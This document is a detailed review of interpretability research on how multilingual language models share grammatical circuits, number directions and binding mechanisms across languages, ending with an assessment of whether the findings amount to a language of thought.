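Two languages could share a feature for past tense but process it differently. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the attention heads and perceptron layers that models use in English and Chinese.

One task was to continue *Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to* with *Mary*. In BLOOM-560M, some heads detect that *Susan* occurs twice, others reduce attention to that name, and a third group copies the remaining name. Mostly the same heads do this in Chinese. How often each head was active in English correlated at 0.72 with how often it was active in Chinese, compared with 0.48 between this task and a different task in English.

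An English-only model and a Chinese-only model with the same architecture also learned largely similar circuits. Transformers may therefore learn this procedure easily from text in any language. Sharing the procedure is weak evidence for shared grammar, because a model can find the name that occurs only once without knowing what an indirect object is.

The second task was more clearly grammatical. The model had to put an English verb into the past tense, as in *Now I visit. Yesterday I also visited*, or repeat the verb unchanged in the equivalent Chinese sentence. Qwen2-0.5B used the same attention heads to copy the verb in both languages, but the heads that favour past-tense forms were often active only in English. Disabling the last few perceptron layers reduced the share of English prompts where the model's top choice was the right verb from 58% to 18%. The Chinese share, already low at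 25%, fell to 24%.

The past-tense heads also promoted Chinese verbs followed by 了, which often marks a completed action. They may therefore represent something common to both languages, even though the model needs them mainly for English.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and five model families. They used prompts such as *Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he*, translated into each language. They changed the pronoun, copied in the output of one attention head at a time from the original run, and measured how far each head restored the original verb form. The important heads were much more similar between two languages whose verbs change with the subject than between one such language and a language whose verbs don't change. English verbs change only in the third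 person singular, and the important heads for that form were more like those in languages whose verbs change than the heads for *I speak* or *you speak* were.

Gidi and colleagues conclude that models reuse the same circuitry when languages require the same grammatical operation. Measurement may explain part of the difference between languages. When a verb has the same form for every subject, copying a head's output can restore very little, which makes the ranking of heads less reliable. But the heads that two languages shared also divided their attention among the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt in similar proportions, which noise wouldn't explain.

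### Learning an intervention in one language and using it in another

An attention head can be active in two languages without its output meaning the same thing in both. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) tested this in Gemma 2B, using a head that writes the subject's number along one direction, with singular at one end and plural at the other. Adding the direction found in English made the model choose plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it made the model choose singular verbs after plural ones. Other likely words stayed mostly the same. However, English and Spanish are fairly similar, and the test verbs were all forms of *be* and *have*.

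Boguraev and colleagues tested such transfer more widely, with three constructions across their fifteen languages. They used mGPT, Tiny Aya and two sizes of Llama 3.2, which have between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters.

| Construction | English example | Next word | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | *The man/men near the cabinet* | *is/are* | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | *James/Mary lied because* | *he/she* | 13 |
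| Filler-gap | *I know that/what she saw* | *the*/full stop | 7 |

In *I know what she saw*, *what* is the object of *saw* but comes before it. Linguists call *what* a filler and the empty object position after *saw* a gap. Because *saw* already has an object, the sentence can end there, whereas *I know that she saw* still needs an object, which might begin with *the*.

For each language and construction, the researchers used distributed alignment search to learn one direction at each layer and each of three sentence positions. They trained each direction for only 100 steps of four examples each, then applied it unchanged to 100 new pairs of sentences in each language. If the model uses the English number direction for Italian too, swapping in the plural value should make it continue the Italian translation of *The man near the table* with *sono* ("are") instead of *è* ("is"). The score rises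 as the intervention makes *sono* more likely and *è* less likely.

In all four models, at every position and for every construction, transfer to other languages was significantly stronger than in either of the two controls, which used unrelated constructions and irrelevant next words such as *dog*.

The interventions also worked best at different positions in different layers. In early layers, they worked best at the word that differs between the two versions, near the start of the sentence. In middle layers, they worked best at the words in between, and in late layers, at the last word before the prediction. The model therefore seems to carry the number or gender forward to the position where it makes the prediction, and to represent it similarly across languages along the way.

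A direction can also apply to several constructions within one language. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) transferred interventions from sentences with question words to other constructions, such as clefts (*It was the cake that she saw*), and found that they generalised strongly. This suggests that models represent something more general than the wording of one sentence pattern.

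### Do the interventions only align translated words?

Because the sentences are close translations of each other, the English direction might transfer to Italian without representing grammatical number. It might instead separate the word *is* from the word *are*, which would also work in Italian if the model represents *are* and *sono* in similar ways.

To test this, Boguraev and colleagues kept the directions and the sentence openings but changed the words the model chose between. They replaced *is* and *are* with *has* and *have* in English, and made similar changes in the other languages. If a direction represents number, rather than only the difference between *is* and *are*, it should also affect the choice between *has* and *have*.

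The number directions passed this test. In all four models and at all three positions, they affected the new verbs in other languages significantly more than they affected irrelevant words, so translation of the verbs can't be the whole explanation. The test is less informative about the subjects, because they stayed the same, but the directions that work at *near* provide some evidence. *Near* is identical in the singular and plural versions of the sentence, so a direction that changes the verb from that position must carry information from an earlier word.

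For filler-gap sentences, the researchers replaced *the* and the full stop with *a* and a comma. Transfer to other languages was still stronger than transfer between constructions, but it was significantly stronger than the effect on irrelevant words in only 4 of 12 comparisons. They suggest this is because they had fewer languages, and because the directions worked so well in their own language that the transfer scores looked small by comparison. They may be right, but it is unclear how much of the filler-gap transfer depends on particular words. They could not run the test for gender because no other pair of words could reliably replace *he* and *she* in every language. The evidence for an abstract variable is therefore strong for number, weaker for filler-gap sentences and incomplete for gender.

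Boguraev and colleagues also argue that simple translation wouldn't make transfer stronger between grammatically similar languages. This argument is less convincing because such languages also tend to have more related words and shared tokens, which could make their translations easier to align.

### Why similar languages transfer better

Boguraev and colleagues measured the typological distance between languages by comparing lists of their syntactic properties, such as word order. Greater distance predicted weaker transfer at all nine combinations of construction and position. Each additional standard deviation of distance lowered the score by 0.32 to 1.04 points. The largest estimate came from only five languages, because German and Dutch put the verb at the end of the clause and so had no matching position.

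Language families explained the pattern less well. Languages within the Romance, Germanic and Slavic families tended to have similar patterns of transfer, but the groups overlapped a lot. The researchers had also expected smaller models to share more because they have less room for separate mechanisms, but found no clear effect of size.

In mGPT, languages that transferred well to others also tended to receive transfer well. These "hubs" were typically close to the typological average of the languages studied. Across the three constructions, the correlation between being a hub and being close to this average was 0.59–0.85, compared with 0.20–0.72 for the amount of training text. These correlations are rough because each construction was studied in only 7 to 13 languages.

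It is hard to tell which kind of similarity between languages matters for transfer. Typological distance was correlated with differences in tokens and in grammatical features from another database, and with the share of related words, and the study had too few languages to separate their effects. Shared tokens can't be the only cause, because transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts.

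In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) found that probes for correct agreement in XGLM-1.7B transferred less well between more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.66. But languages further from the rest also had less accurate probes to begin with. The probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than guessing even in their own language. Excluding these four languages weakened the correlation to −0.47, but it also narrowed the range of distances, which weakens a correlation by itself. This experiment therefore can't establish how much of the original trend came from poor probes.

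Rahbar also steered the model with directions from one language while it processed text in another. Directions from all seventeen languages strengthened the model's preference for correct sentences more than random directions did. This effect appeared to weaken with distance between the languages, but the trend was statistically significant only when the 272 ordered pairs of languages were treated as independent (p = 0.0006), not when the seventeen languages were the independent units (p = 0.155).

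The analysis by Boguraev and colleagues accounts for some languages being better sources or targets of transfer in general, so it avoids part of this problem. It is therefore reasonable to think that similar languages share grammatical mechanisms more closely, though this is less certain than the small p-values suggest. Transfer between distant languages could also be weaker even if they share mechanisms, because their number directions might differ slightly or the model might represent number less clearly in one of them.

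### A variable is not a phrase structure

A shared number direction works much like a variable in a program, which can hold different values and be used regardless of where they came from. The direction's value can come from an English or an Italian subject, and it influences the choice between *is* and *are* as well as between *has* and *have*. The model therefore doesn't need a separate unit for each combination of subject, verb and language. This reuse is part of what a general rule of combination requires.

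But the variable doesn't determine which noun is the subject. In *The men near the cabinet*, a model could choose the right verb form by recording the number of the first noun, without grouping any words into phrases. That rule would work for every English sentence of this type in the experiment but fail for *Behind the trees the man is sleeping*, where the first noun is plural and the verb is singular. An intervention on number could succeed whether the model had found the subject by its place in a phrase or by picking the first noun.

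Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, separated some of the steps in English subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, they found features for a plural noun, for a plural subject of the main clause, and for producing a plural verb. *The men near the cabinets* has two plural nouns but only one subject, so getting from the plural-noun features to the plural-subject feature requires using the sentence's structure. A direction that works just before the verb may correspond only to producing a plural verb.

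Removing the plural features also made the model produce singular verbs, while the singular features were less effective. The model may therefore represent singular mainly as the absence of plural. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) studied whether models transfer the rule for finding a verb's subject from one language to another. They trained small models on one language and then on English. They removed English sentences that could show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun, but included such sentences in the first language for some of the models. They then tested the models on English sentences like *Dogs on the donkey play*, where the two rules give different verb forms.

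When the first language was German, seeing the informative sentences raised accuracy from 52.8% to 54.5% (guessing would give 50%). The gain was 1.0 percentage point for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. Even when the first language was also English, the gain was only 5.5 points. Transfer failed when the researchers gave the two languages separate tokens, even when both were English. In Riemenschneider and Frank's arithmetic experiment, two languages without common tokens did align, but there the model learned both languages together.

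These were small models trained on only 50 million tokens per language, so larger ones may do better. Still, the results suggest that a rule for finding the subject transfers less easily between languages than a value for grammatical number, such as singular or plural.

Filler-gap sentences involve more structure, because the model has to connect *what* to a missing object several words later. One direction could still represent that a filler is waiting for a gap, with the model switching it on at *what* and off at a verb without an object. A model that relied on this signal alone would wrongly accept *I know what she met the man who bought*, because English grammar doesn't allow *what* to be the object of *bought* here. To rule this sentence out, a model needs information about the clause that contains the gap.

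There is some evidence that models represent clauses in more detail than distance in a standard grammatical tree captures. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) compared English sentences in which two words were the same number of steps apart in the tree but separated by different kinds of clause. Structural probes still distinguished the kinds of clause in all 13 models tested, even when the main verb was the same. The study did not test whether this distinction carries over to other languages.

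A stronger cross-lingual test would use sentences with two subjects and two verbs, such as *The man who the dogs chase is tired*. The model has to represent *man* as singular and *dogs* as plural, and match each to its own verb. Researchers could learn an intervention in English that changes only the number of *dogs*, then apply it to the same kind of sentence in Italian. If the two languages share the structure as well as the number variable, the Italian verb for *chase* should become singular. Changing the number of *man* should then affect only the verb for *is*.

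## Can models combine information given in different languages without mixing up its parts?

Binding means keeping track of which parts of a text belong together, such as each subject and its verb in *The man who the dogs chase is tired*.

Binding attributes to the right objects is harder than representing several attributes at once. A model with one feature each for green, blue, square and circle would activate the same four features for a green square and a blue circle as for a blue square and a green circle. Two colours and two shapes can be paired in two ways, and only the text determines which is right, whereas a concept, an operation and an output language fit together in only one way. If the text is in French and the question in English, the model also has to match *carré* to *square* while keeping the right colour attached to it.

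### Tags that hold pairs together

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an early account of how language models keep track of which information belongs to which entity. In the main task, a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then has to name Bob's city. Training can't have taught the model where this Bob lives, so the link between Bob and Thailand must be in its activations rather than its weights.

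Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors of each pair. If e is the k-th person and a the k-th country, their vectors are

f(e) + b(k) and g(a) + c(k),

where f(e) and g(a) represent the person and the country, and b(k) and c(k) are the tags for pair k. Alice and France have the tags for pair 1, and Bob and Thailand those for pair 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

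Addition is enough to keep the pairs apart here, without tensor products, because each sum stays at its own token position. The model still needs attention to find the matching tag.

To test the idea, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags, averaging over 500 samples to cancel out the differences between individual names. They then added this difference to the first person's vector in LLaMA 30B and subtracted it from the second person's. This should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 1%. Exchanging the countries' tags instead reduced it to at most 3%. When they exchanged both, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

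Tags taken from one kind of content also work for another, though less well. In a task with three people and three countries, tags from texts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and about 33% for guessing. Tags from short biographies gave only 47%, and the model used a different mechanism in one question-answering task. Still, a tag that works for both shapes and countries is much closer to a general way to combine information than a separate unit for every pair would be.

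But a tag records only which items belong together, not what role each one has. In *John loves Mary*, John and Mary would share a tag, which wouldn't show who loves whom. In the capitals task, the roles are clear without this information because each pair is a person and a country, and only the person can live in the other.

### Three ways to find the answer

Later work suggested that models find a pair by its place in the text, such as "the second clause". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that this positional mechanism becomes unreliable in long lists and that models combine it with two others.

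The first prompt is *Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?* The right answer is *tea*. The second prompt is *Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?* The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The model's output then depends on what the copied vector contains.

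| Mechanism | What the copied vector indicates | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second clause | *jam* |
| Lexical | whatever goes with Ann | *ale* |
| Reflexive | the word *pie* | *pie* |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the model reads *Tim loves tea*, the vector at *Tim* can't include anything about *tea*, which comes later. To answer *Who loves tea?*, the model therefore has to find Tim and form a pointer to him, then use that pointer to retrieve his name.

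The copied vector might have contained the answer *pie* itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced *pie* in the second prompt with *cod*, a word that wasn't in the first. The model did not answer *cod* when they copied the vector at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So the vector at the earlier layer contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt.

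In lists of 20 clauses, position almost entirely determined Gemma 2 2B's answers for clauses at the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of its answers for clauses in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring clauses, as though the model represented position only roughly. A formula that combined the three mechanisms gave probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1 to the model's. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating every clause as equally likely. The mixture of mechanisms was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

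These prompts were all in English, and a change of language might affect the three mechanisms differently. The position "second clause" is the same in French and English, but a pointer to *jam* might not match *confiture*. A model that reads in one language and answers in another might therefore rely more on position and make more mistakes in the middle of long lists.

### Reading in one language and answering in another

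*Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty et al., 2026) introduces M²BIND, a benchmark in which a text and a question about it can be in different languages. It tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In one example, an image shows a cyan cube and a yellow cone. The text reads *The cyan object contains item P. The yellow object contains item I*, and the question is *Which item does the cone contain?* The model has to see that the cone is yellow and then find the item that the text pairs with yellow. The languages of the text and the question vary independently, while the image and the right answer stay the same. Because the items are letters, the model doesn't have to translate its answer.

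The main experiment tested LLaVA-1.5-OV-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on all 16 combinations of English, French, Mandarin and Arabic. For each prompt, the margin is the log-probability of the right item minus that of the wrong one. The table shows the average margin.

| Language of the text | English question | French question | Mandarin question | Arabic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
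| English | 5.45 | 5.20 | 3.85 | 3.40 |
| French | 5.10 | 5.25 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| Mandarin | 4.10 | 3.85 | 4.95 | 2.80 |
| Arabic | 3.75 | 3.50 | 2.85 | 4.55 |

When everything was in English, the margin of 5.45 meant that the right item was typically about 230 times as likely as the wrong one. With a Mandarin text and an Arabic question, the margin of 2.80 meant that it was about 16 times as likely. Accuracy fell much less, from 99.5% to 90.0% (guessing would give 50%), because an answer counts as correct if the right item is even slightly more likely.

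Mandarin and Arabic are harder for this model even without mixing, but that doesn't explain the whole drop in the margin. The margin falls by 0.50 when everything is in Mandarin and by 0.90 when everything is in Arabic. If a Mandarin text and an Arabic question each lowered the margin by no more than these amounts, combining them would leave a margin of at least 4.05. The remaining 1.25 of the drop seems to come from mixing the languages.

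Combining related languages worked well. Every combination of English, Dutch and German had a margin of at least 5.00, and so did every combination of French, Italian and Spanish. Since these languages share an alphabet and many similar words, the results don't show which kind of similarity matters. Mandarin or Arabic questions about an English or French text were harder than the reverse, by 0.25 to 0.35.

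To find out where the model represents the pairs, Chakraborty and colleagues swapped its vectors for the two objects at one layer at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the correct item fell. The drop was largest at about layer 15 when the text and the question were in the same language, and at about layer 20 in mixed prompts. The researchers attribute the difference to extra computation needed to reconcile the two languages.

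The peak was lowest for Mandarin with Arabic, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A perfect exchange would make the right item only as likely as the wrong one had been, so its log-probability would fall by exactly the margin between the two. A smaller margin would therefore mean a smaller drop, regardless of where the model represents the pairs.

A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, didn't show the same collapse. Its margin was 5.85 for English alone and 6.67 for an English text with an Arabic question. A Mandarin text with an Arabic question scored 4.85, higher than Mandarin alone (3.71) or Arabic alone (4.43). Accuracy was at least 95% in every combination. The lowest margins again involved Mandarin and Arabic, but mixing languages didn't consistently lower the margin. The LLaVA results therefore show that a model can lose track of pairs when the language changes, but not that models generally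 do.

### Could longer prompts explain the loss?

Some languages need more tokens than others for the same content. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, an M²BIND prompt averages 1,450 tokens in English, including the image, and 1,850 in Arabic. They also report that 12% of Arabic prompts and 5% of Mandarin ones exceeded the context limit and lost part of their content, while no English prompt did. If the lost part contained the relevant pair, a wrong answer would not be evidence of a binding failure.

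It is hard to know how far to trust these figures. The image should use the same number of tokens in every language, and the published English example has only 23 words of text, so it's unclear where 400 extra tokens would come from. The paper also gives two values for the same drop in score. Prompts entirely in Arabic score 0.90 below English ones in its table of margins, but 2.55 below in its table on tokenisation. For Mandarin, the two values are 0.50 and 1.70. If the larger values are right, Mandarin and Arabic each lower the score so much on their own that combining them may cause no further drop.

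Still, length is unlikely to explain why mixed prompts did worse in the main table. An English text with an Arabic question should need fewer tokens than the same prompt entirely in Arabic, yet its margin was lower (3.40 versus 4.55). Comparing only prompts that fit within the limit would give a better estimate of the gap that length doesn't explain.

### The same tags in Spanish

A text-only experiment suggests that a language model uses the same part of its activation space for binding in English and Spanish. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) set out to read whole facts, such as "Carol lives in Italy", from the activations of Tulu 2 13B. They trained probes to recognise names, countries, jobs and foods, then needed a way to tell which attribute belonged to which person.

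To do this, they looked for the subspace that contains the tags. They took texts about two people and moved the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, which reduced the model's answers to chance. They then calculated which small changes to a person's vector and a country's vector would together restore the correct answer. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap the pairs. The method builds facts by matching each attribute to the person whose vector is most similar within these dimensions.

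Feng and colleagues fitted their method on simple English sentences, then tested it on short stories translated into Spanish. Each story described two people and gave three attributes for each. The method recovered all six facts, with no false ones, in 26% of the Spanish stories, compared with 55% of the English versions. When they replaced the method's subspace with a random one, the Spanish figure fell to 0%.

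Much of the difficulty in Spanish came from recognising the words. The probes found the right names in 92% of stories, the right countries in 88% and the right jobs in 74%, but the right foods in only 58%. If these errors were independent, all the words would be right in about 35% of stories, and the method would have paired them all correctly in about three-quarters of those. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, it would have paired them all correctly in 45% of the stories where all the words were right. Random pairing would succeed 1 time in 64. Binding therefore seems to have carried over to Spanish better than word recognition did.

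One reason for caution is that the subspace partly reflects word order, which translation tends to preserve. Another is that each story was in one language, so the method only compared Spanish tags with other Spanish tags. It would work equally well if the model used the English tag for pair 1 as the Spanish tag for pair 2 and vice versa. Two tests would reveal such a mismatch: using a text that introduces people in English and their jobs in Spanish, or copying tags from an English run into a Spanish one, as Feng and Steinhardt did between tasks.

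### Joining two documents

Combining information can also mean using one fact to find another. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, asked models questions such as which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and another says she was chief of protocol. The researchers translated the questions and documents from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They removed any question that the tested models could answer without all the documents, so that memorised facts wouldn't be enough.

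Changing the language of each document separately shows which step gets worse. The scores below are for Gemma 3 27B and measure how many words its answers share with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| First document | Second document | English questions | Average, five question languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | Language of the question | 56.08 | 44.91 |
| Another language | Language of the question | 55.49 | 45.22 |
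| Language of the question | Another language | 48.58 | 42.12 |
| Another language | Another language | 48.16 | 43.00 |

The second row is the clearest test of combination, since the model has to take the name Shirley Temple from a document in one language and use it with a document in another. Gemma's score hardly fell. Averaged over all the models tested, changing the first document's language lowered the score by 0.83 points, while changing the second's lowered it by 8.49. Each change puts the two documents in different languages, so if the difficulty lay in joining facts across languages, the two drops should have been similar.

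One likely reason for the difference is that the model has to translate the answer, which is in the second document, into the language of the question. Answers in the wrong language became more common for Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions. Meng and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the loss to reasoning. They had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 2,500 of Gemma's answers, and the main problems were factual errors and imprecise answers. But a model that correctly connects the two documents can still give a factually wrong answer because it misread the second one.

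They also asked about each step separately. Gemma had both steps right in 3–18% of its wrong answers when everything was in one language, and in 5–11% when the languages differed. The 18% was for questions and documents entirely in Chinese. In four of the five question languages, these errors made up a smaller share of all errors in mixed-language prompts than in single-language ones.

Gemma also sometimes got the final answer right but failed to name the linking person or thing. This happened in 33% of its correct answers when Chinese questions came with documents in other languages, compared with 16% when everything was in Chinese. Gemma still used the first document in these cases, since removing that document's words made the right answer less likely. Perhaps the model represents the link well enough to use it but not to name it in Chinese.

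Longer chains appear harder to follow across languages. When the question was in English, having at least one document in another language lowered Gemma's score by 5.3 points with two steps, 5.6 with three and 9.6 with four. Longer chains have more documents that the model can misread, so this alone doesn't show that the model gets worse at combining information.

*XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) extended this kind of test to 24 languages by putting each paragraph in a randomly chosen language. A Portuguese question about a series of books might depend on a Swedish paragraph and a Dutch one. The three systems tested scored 10 to 16 points lower when neither supporting paragraph was in the question's language than when one was. They lost 12 to 24 points when the evidence was in a different script. A model that only had to pick out the relevant sentences lost less than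 2 points in each comparison.

Barati and colleagues conclude that combining evidence is more sensitive to language than finding it. However, unlike the sentence-picking model, the systems that combined evidence also had to write an answer in the language of the question. Their benchmark makes it hard to separate the effect of combining evidence from that of writing the answer, because only 4.4% of its questions have supporting paragraphs in the same language.

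### Chaining facts from memory

When the facts come from memory, a wrong answer may simply mean that the model doesn't know one of them. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Bridge Routing Heads*. They asked questions such as what the capital of tennis player Rod Laver's country is, in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each language, they kept a question only if the model could answer both steps separately in that language. They also dropped any question that the model could still answer when part of it was removed.

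Even so, Llama 3.1 70B answered only 30–35% of the full questions correctly, depending on the language, with English at 35%. Qwen 2.5 72B got 41% right in English and 25–33% in the other languages. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and the selection had removed the easiest questions. But the low English scores show that chaining is a separate problem from recall and from any weakness in other languages.

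Kim and colleagues then looked for attention heads that carry the intermediate answer, here Australia, to the end of the prompt. Such a head should matter for finding Australia and for the full question, but not when the prompt already mentions Australia. In Llama, they found 70 heads, out of 5,120, that fit this pattern in all five languages. Replacing these heads' outputs with average values reduced the typical probability of the right answer to between an eighth and a fifth of its original value. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had little effect.

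Other heads were language-specific, and two languages rarely shared any of them. Disabling these heads did much less damage in Llama, but it did substantial damage in Qwen, which had fewer shared heads and more language-specific ones. Llama therefore seems to rely more on a shared mechanism than Qwen does.

The researchers also doubled the output of the shared heads on questions that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. This corrected 37–52% of Llama's errors and 12–35% of Qwen's, compared with averages of 10% and 5% for random heads. The models already knew both facts in the other language, so in these cases they lacked a strong enough connection between the two facts.

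Each question was in a single language, and the model had to know both facts in that language, so the experiment can't show whether a model can chain a fact it learned in Korean to one it learned in Spanish. Testing this would require questions whose first step the model can answer only in Korean and whose second step it can answer only in Spanish.

Indirect references also make recall harder within a single language. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally recalled fewer facts, in every language tested, when they had to work out from the context which entity a question was about, although the drop was smaller for larger models. A bilingual experiment should therefore compare mixed prompts with equally indirect prompts in one language, rather than with direct questions.

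Names in different scripts add a complication. Kim and colleagues left names such as *Rod Laver* in English in every language, though they report that translating them made little difference. In Hindi and Marathi, the script can matter a great deal. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) examined cases in which a model failed to match two names written in Devanagari, the script of both languages, but succeeded when the prompt included the Latin alphabet. Copying a few vectors from the successful run into the failing one corrected 50% of 12 Marathi items, 60% of 15 Hindi ones and 71% of 24 English ones. The problem also occurred with English questions, so it came more from the script of the names than from the language of the question. A model that fails to recognise a name in the second document of a chain would seem unable to combine the two facts.

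### New combinations in a new language

Most of these tests use ordinary combinations of facts, and the model may have seen similar ones in training. Benchmarks for compositional generalisation withhold particular combinations from training. *Compositional Generalization in Multilingual Semantic Parsing over Wikidata* (2021) introduced the MCWQ benchmark, in which models translate questions into database queries. For example, "Did Erika Mann's spouse executive produce Friedemann Bach" becomes a query for someone who is married to Erika Mann and was an executive producer of the film *Friedemann Bach*. The training and test questions use the same relations but combine them differently.

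The questions are in English, Hebrew, Chinese and Kannada. Models trained and tested in the same language generalised about equally well in all four. Models trained on English failed on new combinations in the other three.

But some of the translations were wrong. Wang and Hershcovich (2023), in *On Evaluating Multilingual Compositional Generalization with Translated Datasets*, showed that Google Translate had turned the *executive* in *executive produce* into a separate noun in the Chinese question. They checked 42 questions in Chinese and Japanese and found 28.6% of the machine translations in each language unacceptable. They then wrote grammar rules and used them to retranslate all 124,187 questions, and every translation they checked was acceptable. Multilingual models still struggled to generalise across languages, so bad translations were not the only cause of the difficulty.

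Even a correct translation can change what a test measures. The English questions follow 105,461 different patterns, but their Japanese translations follow only 98,431, because some patterns that differ in English are identical in Japanese. A combination that is new in English may therefore be familiar in Japanese.

A low score in Chinese after training on English could also mean that the model can't turn any Chinese question into a query, familiar or not. To isolate composition, one has to compare the model's scores on new and familiar combinations, both in Chinese. Wang and Hershcovich also used systems such as mT5-small, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models might do better.

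None of the binding experiments above requires a model to distinguish two sentences whose roles are reversed, such as *John loves Mary* and *Mary loves John*. They pair people with countries or foods, and colours with items, so the two members of a pair cannot swap places. A model could pass all of them and still confuse *Jean aime Marie* with *Marie aime Jean* when answering in English.

Success at reversing roles may depend on how varied the training data is. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (Wold, Charpentier and Simon, 2025) trained small networks on English-like commands such as *squat twice and crawl*. For each conjunction, one of the eight verbs appeared on only one side during training and always on the other side in the test. The networks did better the more evenly the training commands used all eight verbs on the side where that verb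 appeared in training, regardless of the number of different examples. If natural language works the same way, a model might be able to reverse roles in English, where it has seen most words in many positions, but not in a language with less varied training text. It would then be failing at composition in the second language, even if it knew every word.

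## Do these findings amount to a language of thought?

In 2025, Anthropic suggested that Claude has a kind of universal "language of thought". Its evidence was that the same features for smallness and opposites were active in English, French and Chinese. It described a shared space where thinking can happen before the model translates the result into a particular language. This claim is about which meanings the languages share and where in the model they share them. For Fodor, a language of thought also needed a syntax. An overlap between active features can't show that there is one, so it is much better evidence that Claude's concepts are shared across languages than that they form a language of thought.

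### Six properties

*The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) defends the language of thought hypothesis for human and animal minds, using evidence from fields such as vision, infant reasoning and social psychology. It lists six properties typical of a language of thought. A format can qualify without having all six, but the authors expect the properties to cluster, so that finding one makes the others more likely. The list suggests the following tests for a multilingual model.

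| Property | What would show it in a multilingual model | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Removing one part of a representation leaves the other parts intact, whatever the language | Fairly strong |
| Role-filler independence | John has the same representation as agent and as patient, in English and in French | Moderate in English, weak across languages |
| Predicate–argument structure | Separate parts stand for a property and for the thing that has it, and together make a claim that can be true or false | Weak |
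| Logical operators | One representation of "not" works on any claim in any language | Very weak |
| Inferential promiscuity | The model draws conclusions from a representation in any language without writing out the steps | Moderate |
| Abstract content | A feature represents a category, whatever language or form it appears in | Strong |

Abstract content is the property with the best support. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues give the example of a symbol for bottles that specifies no particular shape or colour. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, collect comparable cases from language models. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures and to descriptions in several languages. Another of its features responds to transport links in general, including ferries, tunnels and wormholes. When researchers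 turned the bridge feature up to ten times its normal maximum, Claude identified itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature affects the output. But abstract content is also the weakest evidence of composition among the properties, because a single unit that stood for the whole of *John loves Mary* in three languages would be just as abstract.

The evidence for discrete constituents comes mainly from experiments that swap one part of a representation for another. Deleting *pink* from the phrase *pink square* leaves *square* untouched, whereas in a picture of a pink square, the same patch represents both the colour and the shape. Claude 3.5 Haiku's representations behave more like the phrase. Lindsey and colleagues replaced *small* with *hot* without changing the operation (finding the antonym) or the output language, even when the features for *hot* came from an English prompt and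 the model was processing a Chinese one. It is less clear that the parts are discrete, because features vary in strength, whereas a word is either in a sentence or not. Replacing the antonym operation with the synonym operation worked only when the synonym features were set to several times their usual activity.

A discrete constituent could still change its identity with context, so that *green* is one symbol in *green apple* and another in *green pen*. Role-filler independence requires a constituent to stay the same whichever role it fills. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think tensor products fail this requirement because they don't preserve the original vectors. By that standard, any code that multiplies fillers by roles fails, however well it works. A weaker standard, closer to van Gelder's functional compositionality, is that the same procedure should recover the same representation of John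 whether he is the subject or the object. Language models roughly meet this standard in English, where Zhang and McCoy could read both subjects and objects using one set of filler vectors. Across languages, classifiers for subjects transfer, and so do the tags that bind people to their attributes, but neither result involves swapping who does what to whom.

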